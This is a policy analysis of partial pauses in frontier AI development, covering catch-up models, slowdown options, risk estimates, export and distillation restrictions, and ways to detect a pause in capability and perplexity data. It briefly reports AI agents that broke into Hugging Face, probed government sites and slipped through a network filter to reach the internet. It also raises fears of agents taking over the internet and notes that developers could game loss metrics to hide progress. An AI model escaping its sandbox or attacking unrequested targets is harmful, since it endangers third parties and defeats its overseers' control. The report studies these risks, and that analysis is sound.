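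| Best developer outside the pause, six months behind at month 0 | World's net delay, 12-month pause at month 0 | 24-month pause at month 0 | 12-month pause at month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that mostly copies the leader | 5.2 months | 12.5 months | 10.6 months |
| Half of the leader's compute, no copying | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| As much compute as the leader, no copying | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |

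The copying outsider in the first row comes from Gan's main example. It can pass the paused leader but is too slow by itself to finish first. In the other two rows, a well-equipped outsider sets the limit, and a longer pause doesn't raise it.

The outsiders' work can also help the participants finish sooner. In the second row, the outsider is ahead of the leader for the last six months of a year-long pause. If it publishes its methods and the leader can adopt them at once, the leader resumes from the outsider's level and finishes at month 21.3 instead of 23.2. The net delay falls to 3.3 months for both the leader and the world. Moonshot and DeepSeek already publish their models' weights, so American companies returning from a pause might not have to rediscover everything that others had learned in the meantime.

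Outsiders may also need fewer chips than people assumed. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows labs to publish algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's low training figures undermine this reasoning, since much smaller clusters might soon be enough. Outsiders would still need Anthropic's methods to train with as few chips, but participants could shorten the delay by publishing those methods during the pause.

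## Choosing between stopping, slowing and holding back non-participants

A leading developer that knows a rival will carry on can stop until the rival has nearly caught up, slow down over a longer period, or keep going and put more effort into safety. It can also try to slow the rival down. Net delay is only part of the comparison, because a six-month delay is worth much more if researchers use it to make AI safer.

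### The options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow American companies, starting with the simplest:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their frontier models, including unreleased ones, and use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Compute floors.** At least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
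- **A wait for new models.** Companies may use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a shorter version.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Gan also considers a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and a rule that moves compute from customers to safety while capability research continues at full speed.

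Under a pause, inspectors would look for any compute that trains or improves models. Under the compute floors, they would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is much harder. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety work would share the benefits with its competitors. In a partial pause, however, non-participants could also read the publications.

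A risk ceiling is the hardest option to enforce because nobody can observe the risk directly. The AI Futures Project prefers this option if assessors judge the risk well, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

### Results when the follower keeps racing

Gan compares these options in the takeoff model, with a leader that starts six months ahead of a racing follower. The follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. In the main case, both developers stop being dangerous when the first of them completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe. The last column shows the results if each developer remains dangerous until it completes the period itself.

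| Leader's choice | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Chance if both remain dangerous until they finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, freed compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 0 | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 31 points | 4.5 months | 86% |
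| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 64 points | 0 | 67% |
| 2.5% on capability research, the usual 5% on safety | 57% | 33 points | 2.9 months | 83% |
| Full-speed capability research, 25% on safety | 57% | 16 points | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 0 (follower overtakes) | 96% |
| Wait before using new models in research | 87% | 36 points | 3.9 months | 97% |
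| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 1.5 months | 99% |

Pausing while doing safety research works best in the main case, and most of the benefit seems to come from the research. It leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 71 percent for a pause that sends all the compute to customers. A leader can also lower the chance from 80 percent to 57 percent without slowing at all, by moving compute from customers to safety. Slowing capability research to 2.5 percent of compute, with no extra safety work, gives the same 57 percent. Combining the two, with 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, gives 41 percent.

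A leader that pauses for the full twelve months uses up its entire lead and has no room for error. If the follower needs only eight months to catch up, it takes the lead four months before the pause ends. For a pause in December 2026, the earlier estimate of catch-up time was four to ten months, so twelve would probably be too long. A shorter pause would give up much of the benefit, because each month of pausing lowers the risk in the table by more than four points on average. The 41 percent option has a risk twelve points higher than the full pause, but the leader always has at least 4.5 months to speed up again.

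The absolute figures depend on the assumed 75 percent risk for a full-speed takeoff and on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. They also depend on how long the takeoff period lasts. At 36 months instead of 18, the best pause starts in month 14.8 and leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 percent for racing.

A lab could go further by taking compute from its customers during the pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a lab that does only safety research for a year, then repeats its original schedule and uses all its spare compute for safety. This leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, excluding danger from a rival. Customers would also get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. In the version that meets Gan's risk limit with the smallest loss to customers, the lab works only on safety for 7.5 months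 and later serves some customers while it catches up. That leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, but customers still lose about half the value they would have received over two years.

### Why slowing the leader late does worst

In Gan's model, when there is no follower, the risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the wait for new models lowers it to 68 percent. When a follower is racing, both measures make catastrophe more likely than no slowdown would.

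A risk ceiling hardly restricts the leader while its AI is weak, but forces it to slow down near the end of the takeoff period, when each month is most dangerous. In Gan's full-speed case, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Under the ceiling, the leader spends much longer at this stage, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up by copying. There are then two extremely capable AI programs instead of one, and the second is backed by much less safety knowledge. The danger from the follower rises from 13 points to 47.

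Waiting before using new models also slows research mostly in later months, because each model improves more on the last as progress accelerates. By Gan's formulas, a lab on the full-speed path that had to use a two-month-old model would do research about 6 percent more slowly in month 2, but 60 percent more slowly in month 18.

The 87 percent figure should not be applied to Amodei's proposal, though. In the companion paper, Gan set each rule to use up a year of the lead, which for the wait took a 21-month delay. The 68 percent figure above comes from that delay, and the comparison with a racing follower almost certainly uses it too. A 60- to 90-day wait would slow the leader far less, and Gan does not report how it would affect the risk.

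The AI Futures Project thinks slowing is most useful late, because AI systems will be able to help with safety research by then. Gan tested the options under ten assumptions about safety research, this time without a follower. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, the risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe by 65 percentage points and the compute floors cut it by 63. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the ceiling raises the chance by about 24 points, while the floors still lower it by 15 and a pause with safety research lowers it by 21.

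The AI Futures Project could be right to favour waiting for better AI before pausing if the leader has no follower and better AI makes safety research much more productive. A racing follower weakens the case for waiting. The group accepts that spending more time at low capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models, because they would then have less to take.

### If the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes

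The main case assumes that the winner can neutralise the danger from everyone else's AI, which is a lot to expect of a company. If instead each developer remains dangerous until it finishes, the pause with safety research drops from first place to below all three steady slowdowns in the table. It leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, only five percentage points lower than racing. The leader may finish safely, but the follower then passes through the same dangerous levels knowing less about safety and able to copy a leader that has already finished.

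The slowest option now does best. A leader that spends 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research takes about 47 months to finish, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. Since they finish together, the result is 67 percent under either assumption. The leader's slow pace gives the follower little to copy for almost four years, so the follower has more time to build its own safety knowledge before its AI becomes very dangerous.

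Gan recalculated three of the options with a more careful follower. In this case, the follower's safety work matters more than the choice between stopping and slowing. The slowdown here devotes 7.7 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety.

| Leader's choice | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns as fast as the leader at full speed | Follower learns half as fast, but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
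|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pause for about 12 months with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Slow down with more safety research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

These figures are a strong argument for publishing safety research during a partial pause, though publishing only helps if the follower uses the research. Some of it would also help non-participants build stronger AI, but keeping it secret could be much worse if the winner can't protect everyone else.

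### Making the follower slower

Participants can also try to extend their lead by reducing how much non-participants copy or how much research they can do. Gan estimates the effects for the main case.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest pause before it overtakes | Chance of catastrophe after that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
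| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion closes half as much of the gap each month | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months and halving the growth of research capacity adds 1.3. Slower growth leaves the follower with all the chips it already has, so these figures don't show that distillation matters twice as much as chips. When catch-up time is twice the lead, as it is here, a 10 percent cut in the follower's own research speed adds about 0.6 months, the same as a 10 percent cut in diffusion. Cutting research speed may be harder, because under the model's square-root rule a developer has to lose 44 percent of its research compute before its research slows by a quarter.

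In November 2026, both kinds of restriction tightened. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the US government and American AI companies as clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in overseas data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November uses licensing requirements to restrict their access to large amounts of this computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been improving their safeguards against distillation.

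The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the plans of two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot thought the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of these people. The chip rule could push the release into 2027.

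These forecasts would matter a great deal to a pause if they were right. For example, a follower that is five months behind and gets half its progress from copying would normally catch up with a paused leader in 6.9 months. It would need 11 months if its own research ran at half speed, and almost 14 if its copying did too.

But Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which a licensing rule may not cause. A longer interval between releases also doesn't have to mean slower progress, because each release could be a larger step. Z.ai was still making progress on 23 November, when it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model whose new design, it says, lets it match models three or four times its size. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, about twice the central estimate used earlier for the lead.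 By early December the rule had been in force for only a few weeks, so these were still predictions.

The effect of each restriction also depends on the other. Chinese developers can use distillation to make up for some of the chips they can't buy (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026). A government that restricts only chips may therefore get less delay than Gan's separate figures suggest.

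Restrictions are more useful if they begin before the pause. In the earlier example, developer A stops at 100 and developer B, at 94, needs 12 months to catch up. If restrictions halve B's rate of copying on the day A stops, B needs about 16 months. If they halve it a year earlier, while A is still advancing, B is more than nine points behind when A stops and needs about 21 months.

Restrictions carry political risks that Gan's table leaves out. China might invest more in its own chips and research, which would make a later pause less effective, or it might refuse to join an agreement. Losing an agreement could be a serious mistake, because with diffusion halved, the longest American pause still leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, while a two-year pause by both countries leaves 7 percent. But if both countries remain dangerous until they finish, the joint pause leaves a 79 percent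 chance, so any agreement would need to continue in some form after the pause.

### Does a partial pause help on balance?

In 2023, critics of the open letter objected that careful developers would obey a pause while careless ones kept going. Some people who wanted strict regulation also opposed an immediate pause, because they thought it would help only if governments used the time to set up lasting oversight and ways to stop dangerous projects. The objection about careless developers is more serious now that the strongest outsiders are only months behind. But the case for pausing is also stronger if Amodei is right that researchers can learn much more about safety from current models.

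A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose a careful leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races, and a careless follower would have a 50 percent chance if it finished first. A pause halves the leader's risk to 10 percent but creates a chance *q* that the follower finishes first. The total risk is then

*10(1 − q) + 50q = 10 + 40q percent*

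The pause helps if *q* is below 25 percent and does harm if it is higher. If safety research during the pause lowered the leader's risk only to 18 percent, *q* would have to be below about 6 percent for the pause to help. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people who agree about how careless the follower is can still disagree about the pause, because they differ on how much safety research would achieve or whether the leader could restart in time.

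Gan's main case favors the pause because the leader is so dangerous to begin with. In the full-speed race, the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 points of risk. The pause cuts the leader's part to 19 and slightly lowers the follower's. The objection is more persuasive when the leader slows down too much. At a 0.85 percent research share, the leader causes only 4 points of the risk and the follower causes 64. The objection should also be more persuasive to someone who believes the leader is already fairly safe, because a pause then has less to fix.

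The AI Futures Project adds that if American companies improved their security during the slowdown, they might even have a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman. It also expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The government would have to notice in time, which hidden Chinese models would make difficult.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), disputes the usual argument that a country should race whatever its rival does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing think the first country to control it could dominate all the others. The paper starts with payoffs that fit this view, then revises them in three steps. The table shows the payoffs for country A.

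| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less than supporters think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Opponents of racing argue that it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war, and leaves too little time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if developers can't stop when a model fails. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development also slows safety research.

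In the second revision, the philosophers doubt that a small lead would let a country dominate others, especially since a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. In the last step, they argue that countries can cooperate on safety and verify each other's promises, which makes mutual restraint better than winning a race. The result is the assurance game described at the start of the report.

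The last step matters most because A still never does worse by racing after the second revision. The philosophers say that racing is no longer the dominant choice at that point, but A gets 3 whether or not it races if B holds back, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The conclusion therefore depends on how much countries can gain from cooperation, and the philosophers do not estimate how likely countries are to achieve it.

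They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they argued that no race had begun, citing low government investment, researchers moving freely between countries, and developers publishing their models. Chinese developers still publish many of their models, but the new American restrictions make the relationship look more like a race. Under the philosophers' definition, a racing country has two priorities, one of which is trying to slow its competitors. A country that paused its own companies while restricting China's would not be racing by that definition, but China might reasonably suspect that it was.

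Gan's comparison covers the case they leave open, because the follower in it races regardless. In it, a leader that pauses and restarts in time still does much better than one that races, at least if the winner can end the danger for everyone. The table of payoffs doesn't include pausing and restarting, since each country in it either holds back completely or races. But Gan counts only catastrophes, and someone who thought a Chinese victory would be almost as bad would want a shorter pause with more time to spare.

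The choice also depends on who pauses. If Anthropic had paused alone in December 2026, it would have had no lead to use up. It could have done more for safety by keeping up with OpenAI while moving compute from its customers to safety research. The leading American developers together had a lead of perhaps four or five months. A joint pause of about three months would have been easier to defend if they had put the freed compute into safety research and published the results. Even a follower that made progress without copying them would still have been behind when they restarted.

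## Telling from capability data whether a pause slowed progress

To judge what a pause achieved, an analyst has to compare the capability record with what would have happened without the pause, which nobody can observe. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work twice in 2026, and these short pauses show how difficult the comparison is. It takes five steps:

1. Write down which activity stopped, at which developer and on which dates.
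2. Choose a measure that responds to that activity.
3. Estimate how the measure would have moved without the pause, preferably before seeing the results.
4. Allow for the time between training a model and releasing it.
5. Check what other developers released in the meantime.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

In July, Altman said that OpenAI had to pause model training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These were probably the same pause, because Fortune (2026) tied the two weeks to the July incident, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the September pause as the company's second in three months.

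The episode had several parts, though, and OpenAI gave no exact dates for any of them:

- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared other work case by case.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.
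- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run was still waiting on 18 August.

Altman's remark could refer to either of the first two. OpenAI's second reason for caution was early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not name a test that its models had to pass before the two weeks ended.

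The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system by attacking it again. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

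It is unclear exactly when the pause began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* counts it from 20 September, but Condon reported that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The wider halt may therefore have lasted only about six days. It is also unclear whether pretraining stopped. The words "with tool-use" could apply to the training as well as the inference, and pretraining doesn't use tools, so the pause may not have covered it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* described the restart as a return to reinforcement learning and internal use.

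An analyst who relied on news dates would badly misjudge the length of the pause. Condon's report appeared on 26 September and OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the analyst would infer a pause of almost four weeks.

### What a 12-day stop costs in ECI points

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If OpenAI lost all 12 days from 20 September to 1 October, counting both ends, and would otherwise have advanced at that rate, the loss was

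*14 × 12 ÷ 365 = 0.46 points*

Nobody could detect a loss that small. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is 151.5 to 158.4, which is about 15 times as wide as the loss. A pause would have to last three months to lower a model's score by 3.5 points, about half the width of that range. Comparing several models would reduce the uncertainty, but a single company releases only a few frontier models a year.

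At the same rate of 14 points a year, the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on 9 November equals a little over four months of progress. OpenAI closed the gap sooner because it had another model nearly ready. Converting points to time is therefore useful for comparing a gap with ordinary progress, but not for predicting when a particular rival will catch up.

The trend is also uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year, which would make the five points equal to 3.6 months of progress. The rate has also changed a great deal without any pause. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning. If a pause had halved the pace of progress soon afterwards, progress would still have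 looked normal compared with the older trend.

Checking several measures helps, but their results can differ. In a separate analysis of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI used four measures, including the ECI, METR's task-length estimates, and a combined score on mathematics tests. Progress on METR's measure sped up by only 40 percent in 2024, and the change came in October, six months after the ECI's. If two good measures can differ by six months on the date of a large acceleration, they are unlikely to give the same answer about the effect of a two-week pause.

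OpenAI's new safeguards may have slowed it more than the September pause did. The company estimated in August that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. If half of OpenAI's research compute goes to monitored inference, the same chips do 9 percent less work. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, research then runs almost 5 percent slower, a loss of about 17 days of progress a year. The one-half share is a guess, but the monitoring is ongoing, while the pause lasted only 12 days.

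### What developers released during and after the pauses

| Date in 2026 | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | ECI 166 |
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to selected partners | ECI 166 |
| 23 October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Later the top open-weight model |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users | First on Artificial Analysis's index |
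| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | ECI 174, a record |
| By 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Third on Artificial Analysis's index |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI also stayed active in public, holding its developer conference on 29 September, two days before it resumed training (photograph in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

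The frontier was also ahead of its trend. A line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year reaches about 168 on 9 November 2026, six points below Fable 5.2's score. Even at 16.6 points a year, the line reaches only 171.

OpenAI paused to repair its security, not to slow the whole field, so continued progress at the frontier doesn't mean its pauses failed. Anthropic, which had not paused, set the November record. When several companies are nearly level, a pause by one hardly affects the frontier, as we saw in the earlier comparison of possible pauses. We also can't tell from the capability data how much higher OpenAI's own scores would have been without the pauses.

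A pause can hurt a company without noticeably changing the capability trend. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. If the pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 12 days, then without it OpenAI would have released that model before Fable 5.2 and reached the new capability level first. The frontier would have reached that level only a few days earlier.

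The autumn releases also don't show that the companies were insincere when they endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. None of them had agreed to a limit or a starting date. Google gave Argon to its partners 18 days later, so it must have done most of the training before the endorsement. A laboratory that stopped all training could still release finished models for some time. The number of releases is also a poor measure of the speed of progress, since a company can sell several versions of similar ability.

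By the same reasoning, the releases provide no evidence that anyone slowed down. On 8 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's research was speeding up while its chief scientist hoped the industry would slow. Work that companies begin after a promise is a better test than models they had almost finished. One example is Anthropic's next model, since the company decided to delay pretraining it by at least six weeks. At the usual rate of progress, though, six weeks amount to only 1.6 ECI points, and the delay would affect releases in 2027 at the earliest.

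### The pattern a longer partial pause should leave

According to the catch-up calculations, the record score should stay flat during a long partial pause until the best non-participant matches it, then rise at that developer's pace. The table applies the simple catch-up formula to a hypothetical case in which the leading American companies all stopped in early December 2026 at an ECI of 174, with the best outsider five months behind and improving by 14 points a year.

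| Months after the pause begins | No pause | Outsider copies nothing | Outsider gets half its progress from copying | Outsider gets 80 percent from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 177.5 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| 6 | 181 | 175 | 174 | 174 |
| 9 | 184.5 | 179 | 175 | 174 |
| 12 | 188 | 182 | 177 | 174 |
| 24 | 202 | 196 | 184 | 177 |

After three months the record is only 3.5 points below the path without a pause, which is hard to distinguish from a gap between releases. After six months the shortfall is six or seven points, but the three outsiders still look almost the same, so the data can suggest that the pause worked before anyone can tell how long the effect will last. The slope after the outsider catches up is much more informative. If the record climbs by 14 points a year again, the pause delayed progress only by the length of the leaders' original lead. If it climbs by three points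 a year, the outsider had depended heavily on the leaders.

In a real partial pause, the first clear improvement after the flat period should come from a developer outside the agreement. If it comes from a participant, that participant may have resumed development or released a model it finished before the pause.

Developers do keep finished models unreleased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that Kaplan included in his charts of the company's progress. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had stopped all development in early December and released that model in February, public capability data would have shown progress two months into the pause, even though the company was fully complying. An analyst should therefore expect the flat period to begin only when participants have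 no finished models left to release.

### Perplexity, a measure from inside the laboratory

Developers can measure pretraining directly, without waiting for a release. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The less probable the model considered the token that actually comes next, the more it was surprised. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the standard formula:

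*surprise in bits = −log₂(probability given to the actual token)*

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth, the surprise for each token was 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. This average is the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to that average, or 4 here, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

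Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. He thinks most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text, so developers should track the predictor's quality. He published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, although they help competitors judge the company's position. Lorica notes that perplexity remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

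*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a six-month halt in pretraining would leave loss 0.078 higher than it would otherwise have been. That is more than OpenAI gained in three years at the old rate, so a long halt should be easy to see. A twelve-day halt would leave loss only 0.005 higher, which may be hard to detect because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text from its own code.

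The steeper fall in pretraining loss doesn't show that OpenAI's pauses were ineffective. The fall began months before the July breach, and the summer pause stopped reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November that improves on GPT-6.2 Astra. This is consistent with pretraining having continued throughout September, but one model isn't enough to confirm that.

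### What perplexity misses

Loss can stay flat while a company makes rapid progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time, the company was improving its models through later rounds of training and teaching them to reason, but an analyst with only these scores might have concluded that it had paused.

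Kaplan made the same objection in December, when he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists several of his comparisons. The last column is a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
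| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan also objects to limits based on loss. A company could change its score by altering how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues illustrate manipulation with a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign every Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice such an obvious trick and could read the training code and data to look for subtler ones. During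 a pause, a participant could use a similar trick to hide progress.

Companies measure loss with different code and text, so their scores can't be compared directly. Kaplan thinks only the slopes can be compared between laboratories. This matters less for detecting a pause than for setting a common limit, because the analyst mainly needs to know whether each participant's own curve has flattened. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

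Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if pretraining halted. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that, at the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 ECI points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a year without better pretraining would reduce the gain by about 6.4 points. That difference is within the range of uncertainty for Gemini 3 Pro, but the loss curve would be flat for the whole year.

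### Hidden progress and chip shortages

Outsiders could mistake several other situations for a pause. Comparing public scores with measurements from inside the participating companies can separate most of them.

| What happens at the participants | Loss of their newest internal model | Capability of their newest internal model | Their best public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capability work stops | Flat | Flat | Flat once finished models are out |
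| Only pretraining stops | Flat | Rises more slowly | Rises more slowly |
| Only reinforcement learning stops | Falls | Rises more slowly | Rises more slowly |
| Only releases stop | Falls | Rises | Flat |
| They run short of chips | Falls more slowly | Rises more slowly | Rises more slowly |

A halt to releases looks exactly like a full pause if only public scores are available. Outside evaluators could tell the two apart in a day if they could test the company's newest internal model and be sure it was the newest. Companies should record their scores before the pause to give evaluators a baseline. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. Tracking the research speedup would be especially useful, because a company could make its research faster during a pause without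 training a frontier model.

A shortage of chips is harder to distinguish from a partial slowdown, since both slow progress without stopping it. But a general shortage should also slow non-participants and raise the price of renting chips as companies compete for them. In a pause, participants have chips to spare, so rental prices should fall or customers should get faster service.

Restrictions on the developers that didn't pause would also make the data harder to interpret. If the American leaders had paused in December 2026, the new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres would have taken effect only two weeks earlier. A long flat period in the capability data could then have come from the pause, the limits or both. To separate the two effects, an analyst could look at Chinese developers' progress before they caught up with the leaders. The simple formula predicts how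 quickly they would slow down as they ran out of things to copy, and a much sharper slowdown in the first months would point to the limits.

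## What a partial pause tells rivals, governments and the public

Capability data take months to show whether a pause slowed progress. Rivals, governments and the public react much sooner, so their reactions depend on what they think the pause means. If OpenAI stopped training tomorrow, people could explain it in at least six ways.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
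| The developer found a danger | It reports a specific incident or failed test and stops the work involved | It goes on using the same model in the same way internally |
| It wants regulation that protects it from competitors | It asks for costly approvals, or for weaker liability in return | The rules it supports bind it more tightly than smaller rivals |
| It is preparing to sell shares | It drops the commitment soon after the sale | It made the commitment long before the sale, or keeps it when investors object |
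| It is colluding with rivals | Prices rise, or the companies also hold back harmless products | Each company acts alone, or outsiders set the terms |
| It is short of chips | It postpones its largest training runs and rations customers | It has chips standing idle, or customers get faster service |
| It has made a breakthrough | An unreleased model performs far above the public ones | Outside evaluators with full access find no such model |

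Several of these can be true at once. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, said that Amodei was surely sincere in September but that his proposals would also help Anthropic's business.

### Fear of what the models might do

Amodei's stated reasons for his September proposal were AI's growing role in building its successors and July's breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

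Researchers at both companies had already expressed similar fears. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's Pachocki said that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

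Coxon's resignation is better evidence of real fear than a company statement, because he gave up a job and got no protection from competitors in return. But it doesn't support Anthropic's claim to be acting responsibly, since he left because he thought the company wasn't.

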